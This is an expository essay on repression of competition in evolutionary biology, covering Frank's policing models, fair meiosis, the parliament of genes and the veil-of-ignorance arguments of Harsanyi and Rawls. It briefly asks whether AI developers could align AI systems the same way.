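# Repression of competition as a way to align the members of a group

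## Background: competition within groups and what it means to repress it

In evolutionary biology, repression of competition is any mechanism that reduces what a member of a group can gain at the expense of the other members. The idea is that members who cannot gain at one another's expense can do better only by making the whole group do better.

Herders who share a pasture can all end up with less milk when each competes for a larger share. Suppose ten herders keep ten cows each on common land, and the herd gives 1,000 liters of milk a day. Each herder's success is their share of the yield multiplied by the total yield, which is a tenth of 1,000, or 100 liters. If one herder adds five cows, the extra grazing lowers the total to 950 liters, but this herder now owns 15 of the 105 cows and gets about 136 liters, while the other nine get about 90 each. Every herder has the same incentive to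 add cows. If all ten add five, each share returns to a tenth, but the total falls to 500 liters and each herder gets 50. A herder who then goes back to ten cows while the others keep fifteen gets even less, about 38 liters.

This is the tragedy of the commons, a phrase that biologists took from a 1968 article by Garrett Hardin. In *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2009) describes it as a conflict between an individual's share of a resource and the resource's total value.

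Suppose the herders now agree to pool the milk and divide it equally. A herder who adds five cows gets a tenth of 950 liters, or 95, and so loses five liters, whereas adding them before the agreement gained 36 (ignoring the cost of keeping the cows). The herder may be as greedy as before but no longer has a reason to add cows.

Developers of AI systems decide which versions to copy, train further and deploy, so they have more control over which systems succeed than any herder has over the success of other herders. Could developers use this control to stop AI systems from gaining at the expense of one another or of people? If they did, would the systems then work for the good of the whole?

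### Fitness, relatedness and selection at two levels

An individual's fitness is its expected genetic contribution to future generations, and it matters only relative to the fitness of others. "Natural selection" here means only that heritable traits become more common when their bearers have higher fitness.

In a population of many groups, selection within a group favors whoever takes the larger share, so greedy grazing spreads even though it harms the neighbors. Selection between groups favors the members of productive groups, because a well-kept pasture feeds more offspring. Selection between groups has an effect only if members of different groups compete with each other. If every pasture sent the same number of young herders into the next generation, regardless of how much milk it gave, producing more would give the herders there no reproductive advantage.

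Relatedness determines how the two balance. In the models that follow, relatedness (r) is how strongly a member's trait predicts the average trait of its group, including that member. In a group of clones, r is 1. In a group of five strangers, it is 1/5, because each member makes up a fifth of the average. In a group of five full siblings, it is 0.6, because the member itself contributes 1/5 and its four siblings contribute 4/5 times 1/2, the genetic correlation between siblings. Family descent is the usual cause of relatedness in nature, but Frank points out that the definition does not require it. People who choose like-minded neighbors produce the same kind of correlation.

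High relatedness favors self-restraint through a process called kin selection. Relatives tend to graze alike, so a moderate grazer has moderate neighbors and good grass, while greedy grazers and their neighbors strip the ground bare. When r is 1, all neighbors graze identically, so none can outdo another.

Griffin and colleagues tested both factors in a 2004 experiment that Frank recounts. Their bacteria secrete a molecule that scavenges scarce iron. Making it uses resources, and any nearby cell can take up the iron. The researchers varied how much they mixed different clones, since more mixing lowers relatedness. They also either let groups compete, with each contributing to the next round in proportion to its growth, or made all groups contribute equally. Production of the molecule stayed higher when groups were less mixed and when they competed with each other, as the theory predicts.

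### Fair meiosis

An animal's body cells carry two copies of most genes, one from the mother and one from the father. An egg or sperm cell, called a gamete, carries only one of the two. Meiosis, the cell division that makes gametes, gives each copy a one-half chance of entering any given gamete.

The two copies resemble two herders on one pasture, with the animal's offspring as the yield, but the lottery fixes each copy's expected share at a half. A copy that gives the animal a stronger heart can spread only because the animal then has more young. The rival copy in the same body benefits equally, and both gain on the copies in animals with weaker hearts. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, suggests that this was the first biological problem anyone understood in terms of repression. Repression works so well here that it is easy to overlook, and people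 speak of "the genome" as one thing and forget that its parts could compete.

Some gene copies enter more than half of an animal's gametes, which biologists call meiotic drive. Suppose such a copy enters 90 percent of the gametes but causes the animal to have a fifth fewer offspring. For each offspring a healthy animal would have, the driving copy is passed on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary copy in a healthy animal. The driving copy therefore spreads even though it reduces the number of offspring. A gene copy on another chromosome still has a one-half chance of entering each gamete, but because the animal has fewer offspring, it is passed on only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times. A mutation there that disables the driving copy restores this figure to 0.5, minus any harm the mutation itself does, so selection favors the mutation as long as that harm is smaller than the harm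 it prevents.

Genes have no intentions, and Frank warns that talk of their "interests" can mislead. The disabling mutation spreads because of an immediate advantage, not because of any long-term benefit to the genome. The lottery represses competition simply by being random, whereas the disabling gene does something closer to policing, which is repression that members or enforcers carry out at some disadvantage to themselves.

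### Kin selection, reciprocity and delayed punishment

Kin selection and repression both reduce competition within a group, but in different ways. Kin selection makes relatives less inclined to compete, so they hold back even when they could take more. Repression limits the opportunity to compete, so it can hold together a group of unrelated members. Frank draws one connection between the two: a mechanism that levels payoffs makes members' success rise and fall together, much as if they were relatives.

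Reciprocity requires neither kinship nor leveling. An individual helps a partner at some cost because the partner will help back later, which Gardner, in *The strategic revolution*, describes as scratching each other's backs. Partners can still cheat, but the prospect of losing future help deters them. Frank sets reciprocity aside in his 2003 article because it mostly requires advanced cognition and often makes sense only between two parties. That is a good reason to leave it out of a theory of genes and insects, but a much weaker one when the theory is applied to people.

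Punishment is harder to separate from policing, because the acts can look identical. A herder who stops a neighbor from overgrazing saves grass today and can use some of it. Biologists tend to say "punishment" when the actor gains nothing at the time and can benefit only later, perhaps because the offender behaves better or is gone from the group. Frank models the second possibility as ostracism, in which cooperators accept a loss to expel selfish members in one period and have a more cooperative group in the next. This distinction by timing is imperfect, since an expelled member has also lost the opportunity to compete. The timing matters because a delayed benefit is harder for selection to favor. The benefit must outweigh the punisher's earlier loss, and members who never punished share in it.

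### From Adam Smith to the parliament of genes

The idea is older than evolutionary biology. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith describes a race for wealth and honors in which a man may try as hard as he can to outrun his competitors. But if he jostles one of them or throws him down, the spectators stop indulging him, because this is "a violation of fair play". Smith thought that a society could survive without affection, as a society of merchants does, but not without justice, and that justice requires the threat of punishment.

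Frank counts Smith as a precursor, along with John Harsanyi and John Rawls, who derived fair rules from ignorance of one's own position. Frank admits he is unsure exactly what Smith meant by justice. The comparison is also loose because Smith's runners can still win by running faster, while neither copy of a gene in fair meiosis can gain an advantage over the other.

The biologist Egbert Leigh brought this idea into genetics. Scientia's *How Ecosystems are Built* (2021), a profile of Leigh, draws the parallel with Smith, saying that natural selection favors genes that restore a fair lottery, much as members of a society suppress unfair competition. Leigh called this the "parliament of genes", a metaphor that the University of Oxford traces to his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*. In a 1977 paper, he wrote of a parliament that regulates itself to prevent "cabals of a few" from profiting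 at the expense of the "commonwealth". Part of his argument is that a cheating gene harms most of the genome, so a mutation that suppresses it could arise and spread at many places in the genome.

Decades later, Scott and West (2019) developed this argument in full in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. They modeled genes that spread by distorting some trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its offspring. A suppressor spreads whenever suppression harms the organism less than the distortion does. Weak distorters therefore survive but do little harm, while stronger ones are suppressed, usually sooner. Selection on the distorters themselves favors stronger distortion, which makes suppression more likely. In the simulations, the majority of genes generally prevailed over the distorters, whatever the genome size or mutation rate. These model results depend on the assumption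 that silencing a gene does the organism little harm. Scott and West give biological reasons for that assumption, but in a group where policing takes a lot of resources, the same reasoning implies that much more cheating would persist.

For some years meiosis was the only compelling example of Leigh's idea, and Frank thinks this is why it led to little at first. The zoologist Richard Alexander supplied another in books of 1979 and 1987, where he argued that conflict between human groups favored societies with laws that limit reproductive dominance within them. His main example was monogamy, which evens out the reproductive chances of young men, who are both the fiercest sexual competitors and the warriors on whom the group depends. This conjecture about human history is hard to test, but it showed that the logic of meiosis could apply to human societies as well as to chromosomes. Frank (2013),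 in *A new theory of cooperation*, recalls being "stunned" to find a new theory in a subject he had thought complete.

### Buss and Maynard Smith on the cells of a body

Also in 1987, Leo Buss applied the idea to animal bodies. Cells mutate as they divide, so a body is a group whose members are not quite identical. A mutant line of cells that became eggs or sperm would leave more descendants, even if it harmed the animal somewhat. Buss argued that animals guard against this by setting aside the germline, the cells that will become eggs and sperm, early in development. From then on, all other cells can promote their genes only by keeping the animal alive and fertile.

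John Maynard Smith replied in 1988 that most of this protection was unnecessary. An animal starts as a single cell, so its cells are nearly perfect copies of each other, and kin selection alone should restrain them. Buss knew about the single-cell start, but he and Maynard Smith disagreed about how often new mutations arise within one body, and whether that is often enough to make competition between cells a serious force.

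According to the 2022 review *Multicellularity in animals*, Maynard Smith's view, which centers on the single-cell bottleneck, has largely replaced Buss's. Apart from cancer, the review finds few cases of cells cheating in complex organisms, and most of those occur in organisms that fuse with one another, which lowers the relatedness among their cells. But it finds that genetic variation and selection among the cells of a body are common, at least in the short term, which is closer to what Buss supposed.

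A 2024 comparative study, *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, found that across species, a strict single-cell bottleneck had no significant relationship with the number of cells or of cell types. The bottleneck did tend to occur together with an early germline, and the study suggests that it matters because it helps an early germline evolve, which then suppresses conflict. If so, Buss and Maynard Smith were each describing part of the same sequence. The evidence is correlational, though, and the germline may not have arisen to repress competition. Plants and many animals have specialized tissues without setting a germline aside, and a 2016 paper, *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, proposes instead that the germline evolved through selection for the quality of mitochondria, the structures that supply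 a cell with energy.

### Frank's "second major force"

Frank came to the problem from kin selection theory. In a 2019 interview, *Revisiting Frank 1995* (Reflections on Papers Past), he recalls that by the 1980s everyone in the field could explain cohesion in groups of near-clones. Some insect colonies and human societies were harder to explain because they were highly cooperative but genetically mixed. He had given up working on social evolution, but returned to it through the study of parasites. Parasites that share a host are in the herders' position because each gains by growing faster than the others, but together they may kill the host.

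In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, Frank (1995) used a simple model in which individuals have two traits, how hard they compete and how much they invest in repressing competition. He concluded that self-restraint through relatedness is not enough to increase social complexity, and that mutual policing and the enforcement of reproductive fairness are also needed.

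In the 2003 article, Frank went further and called repression of competition the second major force in the evolution of cooperation, alongside kin selection. That ranking is a judgment about the history of life that no model could establish. It also depends on how one divides the causes. By 2009 Frank was listing four forces: repression, correlated behavior, regard for a recipient's success, and synergy between partners.

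## Frank's model: how equal prospects make the group's gain each member's gain

The herders in the opening example could meet and agree to share the milk, but genes, cells and insects cannot. Frank therefore treated competitiveness as a heritable trait. He used a short algebraic model with two traits to work out how competitive selection would make the members of a group, and when it would favor members that give up some of their own fitness to reduce competition.

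### Competition without policing

Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, starts with groups that have no policing at all. Each member has a level of competitiveness, z, and z̄ is the average in its group, the member included. The member's fitness, w, is

w = (z / z̄) × (1 − z̄)

The first factor is the member's share divided by a fair share. It is 1 for a member who competes as hard as the average and 2 for a member who competes twice as hard. The second factor is the group's output per head, which falls from 1 when nobody competes to 0 when average competitiveness reaches 1.

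Suppose ten unrelated members all have a competitiveness of 0.5, so that each has a fitness of 0.5. One of them raises its competitiveness to 0.6. The average rises to 0.51 and output per head drops to 0.49, but this member now takes about 1.18 times a fair share and ends up with a fitness of 0.58. The other nine fall to 0.48. Every member has the same opportunity, so competitiveness climbs to 0.9, where each member has a fitness of only 0.1. It stops there because a member who went up to 1, or back down to 0.8, would have a slightly lower fitness, about 0.099.

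To find the stopping point for any group, multiply the equation out, which gives w = z/z̄ − z. Now let one member raise its z a little above everyone else's. The second term costs it exactly the amount of the increase. The first term grows, but the average in the denominator grows too, because the member is part of its group and its relatives tend to share its trait. For each unit by which the member raises z, the average rises by r, so the first term grows by only (1 − r)/z. Gain and loss balance when (1 − r)/z equals 1, and therefore

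z* = 1 − r

The asterisk marks an equilibrium, meaning that once nearly everyone has this value, anyone who deviates does worse. Fitness at that point is 1 − z*, which equals r. Clones do not compete and have a fitness of 1. Five full siblings, with an r of 0.6, have a competitiveness of 0.4 and a fitness of 0.6.

In the 2009 chapter, Frank presents this result as a case of Hamilton's rule, the central condition of kin selection theory, by which selection favors helping when the benefit multiplied by relatedness, r, exceeds the cost. A member who eases off by a small unit loses some of its share, at a cost of (1 − z)/z. If the whole group eased off by that unit, each member would gain 1/z, partly because the total would be larger and partly because its neighbors would compete less hard. This gain is multiplied by r because relatedness measures how much the group tends to ease off when one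 member does. Selection therefore favors restraint when r/z is greater than (1 − z)/z, that is, when z is above 1 − r.

Fig wasps provide a good test of this half of the model. The females of the species that Frank studied enter a fig, lay their eggs and die, and their offspring mate with one another inside the fig before the daughters fly off. Sons add nothing to the number of grandchildren the fig produces. They only win matings that would otherwise go to other mothers' sons, so a mother who makes more sons is like a herder who adds cows. With an extra term in the equation for the grandchildren a mother has through her daughters, the predicted proportion of sons becomes (1 − r)/2. If a mother is related to no one in the fig but herself, that proportion is a quarter with two mothers, 40 percent with five, and close to half with many. Frank controlled how many mothers entered each fig, and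 the proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers. Many studies of other species show the same trend. These results support the direction of the prediction and the part of the theory in which members compete for shares, but they don't test policing.

### Why strangers have a relatedness of 1/N

Strangers do not have a relatedness of zero in these models. If r were 0, competitiveness would rise to 1 and the group would destroy everything it had. A policer could not raise the group's total above zero, because it would have no effect on the group's average.

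A member of a group of N strangers makes up 1/N of the group average, so it receives 1/N of any effect it has on the group, and r is 1/N. Frank stresses this because people often take random grouping to mean that r is zero, and may then conclude that the models require groups of kin. The equations use only the overall r, regardless of how much comes from the member itself and how much from relatives. A group of ten strangers therefore behaves like a huge group whose members have a pairwise relatedness of 0.1.

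A competitor's own z is included in the average z̄, so the ratio z/z̄ can never exceed N, the group's size, even if everyone else's competitiveness is close to zero. In a group of ten, a member who takes everything has ten times a fair share.

Not every trait works this way. Pepper (2000), in *Relatedness in Trait Group Models of Social Evolution*, distinguishes traits that affect the whole group, including the actor, from traits that affect only the other members. Overgrazing affects the whole group, and for such traits relatedness is positive even when members meet at random, and depends on group size. Feeding a neighbor affects only the neighbor, and for such help relatedness is positive only if helpers tend to be grouped with other helpers. Much of the disagreement over whether strangers can evolve to cooperate comes from confusing the two kinds of trait.

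### Adding the police

Frank now gives each member a second trait, a, its investment in policing, which runs from 0 to 1. The group's average investment is ā, and c is the cost of policing to whoever does it. In the 1996 version, fitness becomes

w = [ā − ca + (1 − ā)(z / z̄)] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The first bracket is again the member's share. In a fraction ā of all interactions, policing ensures that every member gets the same, however hard it competes. In the remaining fraction, 1 − ā, members still compete, and what each gets depends on the ratio z/z̄ as before. The term ca is what the member loses by policing. The second bracket is the group's output, which is now reduced only by the competition that policing has failed to stop. If the herders' policing were 0.3, for example, they would split three tenths of the milk evenly and avoid three tenths of the damage to the pasture.

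Policing makes members' shares more equal and protects the group's total. It can prevent direct damage, as when insects destroy each other's eggs, or damage to a shared resource, as with overgrazing.

Can policing get started where there is none? Take a population at the equilibrium described above, with competitiveness at 1 − r and fitness at r, and introduce a rare mutant that invests a in policing and competes like everyone else. The average investment in the mutant's group is ra, because that is how strongly one member's trait predicts the group's. In the first bracket almost everything cancels, leaving 1 − ca, and the mutant's fitness is

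w = (1 − ca) × [1 − (1 − ra)(1 − r)]

which can be rearranged as

w = r × (1 − ca) × [1 + a(1 − r)]

Everyone else has a fitness of r, so the mutant spreads if the other two factors multiply to more than 1. One of them is the fraction of its success that the mutant keeps after paying for policing, and the other is the proportion by which its group's output grows. When a is small, the condition reduces to

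r < 1 − c

The condition is a little stricter for larger investments in policing, because the policer gives up the same percentage of an income that policing has already enlarged. With a cost of 0.2, slight policing can spread when r is below 0.8, but full policing (a = 1) only when r is below 0.75.

| Relatedness (r) | Fitness without policing | Output per head in a rare full policer's group | The policer's fitness when c = 0.2 |
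|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.792 |

When relatedness (r) is 0.1, a policer's fitness is 50% higher than that of the rest of the population, so policing spreads. When r is 0.9, a policer is less fit than the rest, and policing dies out.

The group with an r of 0.1 could be ten strangers, in which case the policer has the lowest fitness of the ten. Its nine neighbors are second-order free-riders, who benefit from the policing without contributing to it, and each has a fitness of 0.19. Policing still spreads because members of different groups compete with each other, so the policer's fitness is measured against the population average, which is still 0.1. If individuals competed only with members of their own group, the policer would lose.

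According to Frank, selection pushes policing toward its maximum once the condition holds, although latent competitiveness also rises. Fitness at full policing is 1 − c, so the fitness of the ten strangers rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

### Low relatedness and the price of policing

Frank was also surprised that distant relatives should be more willing to police than close relatives. An individual that polices among strangers supplies only a tenth of the group's policing and so has little influence, while one among near-clones can expect almost all of them to police as well.

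The table shows why. Output per head rises by 0.09 in both groups, from 0.1 to 0.19 among the strangers and from 0.9 to 0.99 among the near-clones. The gains are equal because the strangers have a great deal of competition but the policer represses little of it, while the near-clones have hardly any but repress most of it. The policer's loss, however, is a fifth of what its share would otherwise bring, which is 0.038 among the strangers and 0.198 among the near-clones. The result therefore depends on the assumption that policing reduces a member's success by a fixed percentage. If it reduced success by a fixed amount, the policer among the strangers would lose this advantage.

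Brandvain and Wade, in *The evolution of competition and policing*, checked the model by following actual genes in families of full and half siblings, one for competitiveness and another for policing. Their long-run results matched Frank's. Competitiveness settles at 1/2 among full siblings and 3/4 among half siblings, and policing can spread from zero if its cost is below those values.

But when they varied one trait and held the other fixed, the relationship with relatedness reversed. At any given level of competition, higher relatedness favors policing, just as it favors other kinds of costly help. Likewise, in Frank's equation, if z is fixed instead of adjusting to 1 − r, slight policing spreads when r is greater than c(1 − z)/z. With a cost c of 0.2 and competitiveness z fixed at 0.5, r must be above 0.2, so five siblings would police and ten strangers would not.

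Low relatedness favors policing only because it increases competition. Frank's claim compares populations in which competitiveness has had time to adjust, so it does not apply to a group of unrelated individuals who compete little for some other reason. Brandvain and Wade conclude that policing evolves by kin selection, the same process that produces altruism, and that the two should not be treated as rival explanations. Selection within families always works against costly policing, but selection between families can favor it, about twice as strongly among full siblings as among half siblings.

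Brandvain and Wade's genetic version also casts doubt on how often real populations reach Frank's equilibrium. Many combinations of the two traits give equal fitness, so a population can settle into a stable mixture of police and civilians, or of strong and weak competitors. New mutations can move it out of that mixture, but they have to arise in a suitable order, and Brandvain and Wade estimate that the time needed grows with the square of the wait for a mutation. If that wait were a thousand generations, reaching the equilibrium would take roughly a million, and they suspect that few species last long enough.

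In the 2009 chapter, Frank also quantifies how closely leveled payoffs resemble kinship. If members already have a relatedness of r and police at level a, their success in obtaining shares has a correlation of a + (1 − a)r. Ten strangers who repress half of all competition would have a correlation of 0.55, almost as high as that of five full siblings. They would still behave differently from siblings, because kinship makes siblings less inclined to compete, while policing makes strangers, if anything, more inclined to.

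### The argument in four premises

The algebra above uses formulas for shares and damage that were chosen for simplicity. The idea that members who cannot compete can gain only through the group does not depend on those formulas. It rests on four premises.

1. A member's success is its share of what the group produces multiplied by the total, minus any private costs.
2. No member can change its share by competing with the others.
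3. The total depends on what the members do.
4. Private costs are leveled too, so that members who make an effort end up no worse off than members who do not.

If all of these hold in a group of ten, each member's success is a tenth of the group's output minus everyone's costs. Whatever raises that figure for one member raises it for all ten, so a member looking only after itself would choose the same actions as a member devoted to the group.

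Without the premise that competing cannot change shares, the model reduces to the original pasture, where the herder with extra cows gains 36 liters while the group loses 50. Without the premise that the total depends on what members do, there is nothing to align. For example, ten heirs who must split a fixed inheritance equally have no reason to fight over it or to work together.

Shares do not always have to be equal. If one partner in a firm has a fixed 30 percent of the profits and costs, and another has a fixed 5 percent of each, both do better when profits rise. Shares that nobody can change are enough for people who work out what is good for them. Under natural selection, expected success must be equal as well as fixed, because a gene whose carriers got a larger share would spread whether or not it did the group any good.

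The premise about private costs is the easiest to overlook, because fair meiosis, the best-known biological example, satisfies it automatically. A gene copy there has no costs of its own. If it makes the animal spend energy, the loss falls on the animal's offspring as a whole, and the rival copy in the same body shares it equally. Herders do have private costs, because a day of digging tires only the herder who does it.

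Suppose the ten herders split their milk equally, and one of them considers digging a ditch. Digging takes effort worth one liter of milk to the herder and adds five liters to the yield, so the group would gain four liters overall. But the digger gets back only a tenth of the extra milk, or half a liter, and so ends up half a liter worse off. The other nine gain half a liter each without doing any work. If the herders also split the one-liter burden equally, each of them, including the digger, would gain a tenth of the four liters, or 0.4 liters.

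Under either an equal split of output or equal prospects, nobody can gain by grazing more cows, so members no longer compete over shares. But the ditch gets dug only under equal prospects, which means that every member has the same expected success after private costs, whatever it does to its neighbors. Under an equal split of output, each member still bears the cost of its own effort. In a group of ten, a member therefore gains from an effort only if it yields more than ten times its cost, and in a group of a hundred it would have to yield more than a hundred times its cost. Self-interested members won't do work that falls short of that threshold, even when it would yield more than it costs and so benefit the group.

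Leveling burdens is also harder in practice. The herders can split the milk just by measuring it, but to share the burden of digging ditches, they have to know who dug, how long it took and how unpleasant it was, and the diggers have good reason to exaggerate.

### What Frank's policing levels and what it leaves alone

The 2003 version of the model makes clear which kind of equality policing provides. Frank adds a private cost of competing, d, and puts all private costs into a factor of their own:

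w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)(z / z̄)] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

A member's fitness is the product of the vigor it has left after policing and competing, its share of the group's output, and that output. For a rare policer with ordinary competitiveness, if competing doesn't reduce vigor, this gives the same fitness as the 1996 equation and therefore the same condition for policing to spread.

When policing is at its maximum, ā is 1, and both the output and every member's share equal 1. Each member is left with 1 − ca − dz, which depends only on that member's own spending. Even perfect policing in this model therefore splits the output equally but does not give members equal prospects, because it does not equalize their costs.

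Policing has the same problem as the ditch. The lone policer in a group of ten strangers has a fitness of 0.152, while its neighbors have 0.19. If the ten shared the loss, each would give up 2 percent of its fitness instead of one giving up 20 percent, and all would have about 0.186. In the model as it stands, policing spreads even though the policer bears the loss alone, because an unpoliced group's output is so low that even a tenth of full policing nearly doubles it. Other useful efforts may not raise output as much.

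When d, the private cost of competing, is zero, policing tends to go either to zero or to its maximum. When d is positive, Frank finds that intermediate levels of both policing and competitiveness are common. Later versions of the model add ostracism, members of unequal strength, and hosts that control the microbes living in them.

### What selection does once prospects are equal

In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen gave at least a partial proof of the general argument. They used the Price equation, which splits the change in a gene's frequency into two parts. The first depends on whether groups with more of the gene have more offspring than other groups, and the second on whether members with the gene have more offspring than members of the same group without it. If all members of a group have the same expected reproductive success, the second part is zero for every gene,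 however much the members differ genetically, so only differences between groups matter.

Reproductive success is what remains after all costs, so this condition amounts to equal prospects, which an equal split of output would not provide. The condition concerns expected success, so a colony can meet it even if some members end up sterile, provided that all had the same chance beforehand.

Gardner and Grafen then asked whether selection in such groups works as if each group were an agent trying to maximize its own reproduction. They looked for six mathematical links between selection and this maximizing. All six hold in groups of clones, and four hold in groups with equal prospects. For instance, when every group is already doing as well as possible, gene frequencies don't change and no rare variant can spread, and when some groups do better than others, genes change in frequency according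 to how well their groups do.

The argument fails when all groups fall equally short of the best. One would expect some new variant to spread and improve matters, but equal prospects do not guarantee it. Imagine a ditch that drains the field only if two herders dig from opposite ends. A single mutant digger achieves nothing, and a rare mutant is unlikely to have another as a neighbor. Clones do not have this problem, because a new variant appears in every member of the group at once. A group with equal prospects can therefore remain stuck in a poor arrangement, even though nobody would lose by leaving it. (This is also why the sixth link fails, by which a population that no variant can invade must be at its best.)

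If any selection remains within groups, none of the six links is guaranteed. Applied strictly, that would rule out nearly every real group. In practice, Gardner and Grafen accept a group as an agent wherever selection within it is negligible, as they think it is for most traits of honeybee colonies. They also point out that policing cannot be explained as something the group does, as an agent, for its own good, because the group becomes an agent only after policing or something like it has removed the internal competition. The theorem describes what follows from equal prospects, so explaining how a group reaches equal prospects still requires a model like Frank's, which includes free-riders and the fitness that members lose by policing.

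Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, disagree that clones are the better case. They argue that equal fitness within the group is what matters, and that repression is just one possible cause of it. Members of a clone can still differ in fitness, for example because some receive more help than others. If the scope for selection is defined to include genetic differences that could exist but do not, equal fitness is enough for the links they examine, but clonality is not. They also give little weight to the problem of the two-ended ditch, since an individual organism may likewise need several mutations at once before it improves.

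On the other definition, which counts only the genes present, they find a different weakness in groups with equal prospects. Suppose groups have four members of two types, A and B. Groups of all A and groups of all B are equally common and do equally well, but mixed groups, with two of each, do better. Within every group, all members have the same success. Mixed groups have more offspring, but they pass on A and B in equal numbers, so selection cannot make either type more common, even though some groups do better than others.

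Twyman and Gardner (2026) may have closed part of the gap in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, where they changed the test to introduce whole groups of a new kind instead of single mutants. A group that arrives from elsewhere with both diggers in place can do better than the others from the start. They suggest that all six links might then hold under repression of competition, but they prove this only for a different case, insect colonies in which one queen does all the reproducing.

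Selection within such a colony is also zero, but because the workers have no prospects of reproducing rather than equal ones. A worker's gene that improves the colony can spread only if the queen is likely to carry it too, so the workers must be at least somewhat related to her. Where members have equal prospects, the group's success can favor each member's genes even if the members are unrelated.

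## Equal prospects and the veil of ignorance

Suppose the ten herders have to choose the rules of their pasture before any of them knows which herder they will be. One will own a large herd and another a single cow, and one may be too ill to dig. Even a herder who cares only about their own success then has no reason to choose a rule that favors the owner of the large herd. The philosopher John Rawls called this condition a veil of ignorance. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi had already used the same idea, in 1945 and 1953.

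Biologists have noticed that fair meiosis resembles the veil, since a gene copy has a one-half chance of entering each gamete and which gametes will carry it can't be predicted. Okasha (2012) examined the resemblance in *Social justice, genomic justice, and the veil of ignorance*. It goes surprisingly far, but it can leave the impression that ignorance is what makes members work for their group.

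### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi wanted to show that a rational person behind the veil would choose based on the average well-being of everyone in the society, as a utilitarian does. Okasha sets out the argument as the economists John Weymark and Philippe Mongin reconstructed it.

Harsanyi begins with a set of possible arrangements of society and a set of members who have preferences among them. Members also have preferences among lotteries, such as a coin flip between free grazing and an equal split of the milk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain consistency conditions, every arrangement can be given a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by the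 probability of that result. Harsanyi assumes that every member's preferences satisfy these conditions.

He then imagines an observer who sympathizes with everyone and can compare, say, being Ana under free grazing with being Ben under an equal split. The observer has an equal chance of becoming each member under any arrangement, and also ranks lotteries by expected utility. The "principle of acceptance" is that an observer who imagines being Ana for certain adopts Ana's own preferences. The last premise, an ethical one, is that society should prefer one arrangement to another exactly when the observer would.

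Let Ana and Ben be the only members. Free grazing has a utility of 9 for Ana, who is good at it, and 0 for Ben, while an equal split has a utility of 4 for each. The observer has an even chance of being either, so free grazing has an expected utility of 4.5 and the equal split has 4. The observer chooses free grazing, and by the ethical premise society should too. For n members, the social utility of an arrangement x is

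u(x) = (1/n) × [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)]

which is the average of the members' utilities. This is the impartial observer theorem. Since the figures are utilities and not liters of milk, they already allow for the fact that a hungry herder gains more from an extra liter, and for any reluctance to gamble.

### Rawls and the worst-off member

Rawls imagined his choosers meeting to agree on the basic principles of a society, a situation he called the original position. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes them as ignorant of their social status, race, gender, abilities and even psychological dispositions. Rawls concluded that they would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. By this rule they would choose the equal split over free grazing, because the worst position has a utility of 4 under the equal split and 0 under free grazing.

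Maximin does not require equality. If a third arrangement gave Ana 20 and Ben 5, Rawls's choosers would prefer it to the equal split, since even Ben gains. Rawls therefore allowed social and economic inequalities if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*) and if positions are open to all under fair conditions. But if Ben got only 3.9, the choosers would prefer the equal split, even if Ana got a thousand.

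Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about how a rational person chooses without information. Harsanyi has the observer treat every position as equally likely because there is no reason to think otherwise. Rawls rejects the calculation of expected utility altogether. According to Okasha, most recent commentators prefer Harsanyi's version because Rawls gave little reason for departing from standard decision theory.

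### What Sen and Weymark object to

The economist Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi's theorem does not establish utilitarianism in the ordinary sense. His objection, which Weymark developed, concerns what the utility numbers measure.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are one way to represent preferences, and other numbers represent them equally well. Replacing every utility in the example with its square root, including the expected utility of every lottery, preserves the order of preference because larger numbers remain larger. Ana and Ben now have 3 and 0 under free grazing, and 2 each under the equal split. The average of their numbers is now 1.5 for free grazing and 2 for the equal split. The observer still prefers free grazing, since no preferences have changed, but it no longer has the higher average.

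Harsanyi's conclusion therefore depends on using the original numbers, which the von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem permits but does not require. Unless there is an independent reason to think that those numbers measure how well people's lives go, the theorem shows only that one can write the observer's preferences as an average. Averaging Ana's and Ben's numbers also requires a way to compare their units, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory does not provide.

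Weymark's own repair starts with well-being instead of preferences. It assumes that well-being can be measured and compared between people, and that a lottery is worth its expected well-being to whoever faces it. The utilitarian conclusion then follows so quickly that Mongin considered it a routine application of decision theory and hardly a theorem. Weymark found the assumption about lotteries especially hard to defend, since it implies that an even chance of misery or bliss is worth exactly as much to a person as a life halfway between.

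### Gene copies in place of citizens

Okasha replaces the members of society with the two copies of a gene, A and a, in one animal. Each social arrangement becomes a list of the successful gametes the animal might leave, showing which copy each gamete carries. A copy "prefers" the list on which it appears most often, meaning that natural selection would favor that list if the copy could affect the result. The animal as a whole does best with the longest list.

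If any list is possible, these preferences conflict. A does better when the animal leaves two gametes, one with A and one with a, than when it leaves three that all carry a, although three are better for the animal. Fair meiosis removes the conflict by replacing single lists with lotteries. An animal that leaves two gametes has four equally likely lists, AA, Aa, aA and aa, so the expected number of A copies is

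¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 1

The expected number of a copies is also 1. With three gametes, the expected number of copies of each allele is 1.5. Ranking the lotteries by either allele's expected number of copies now gives the same order as ranking them by the total number of gametes, which is how the animal ranks them.

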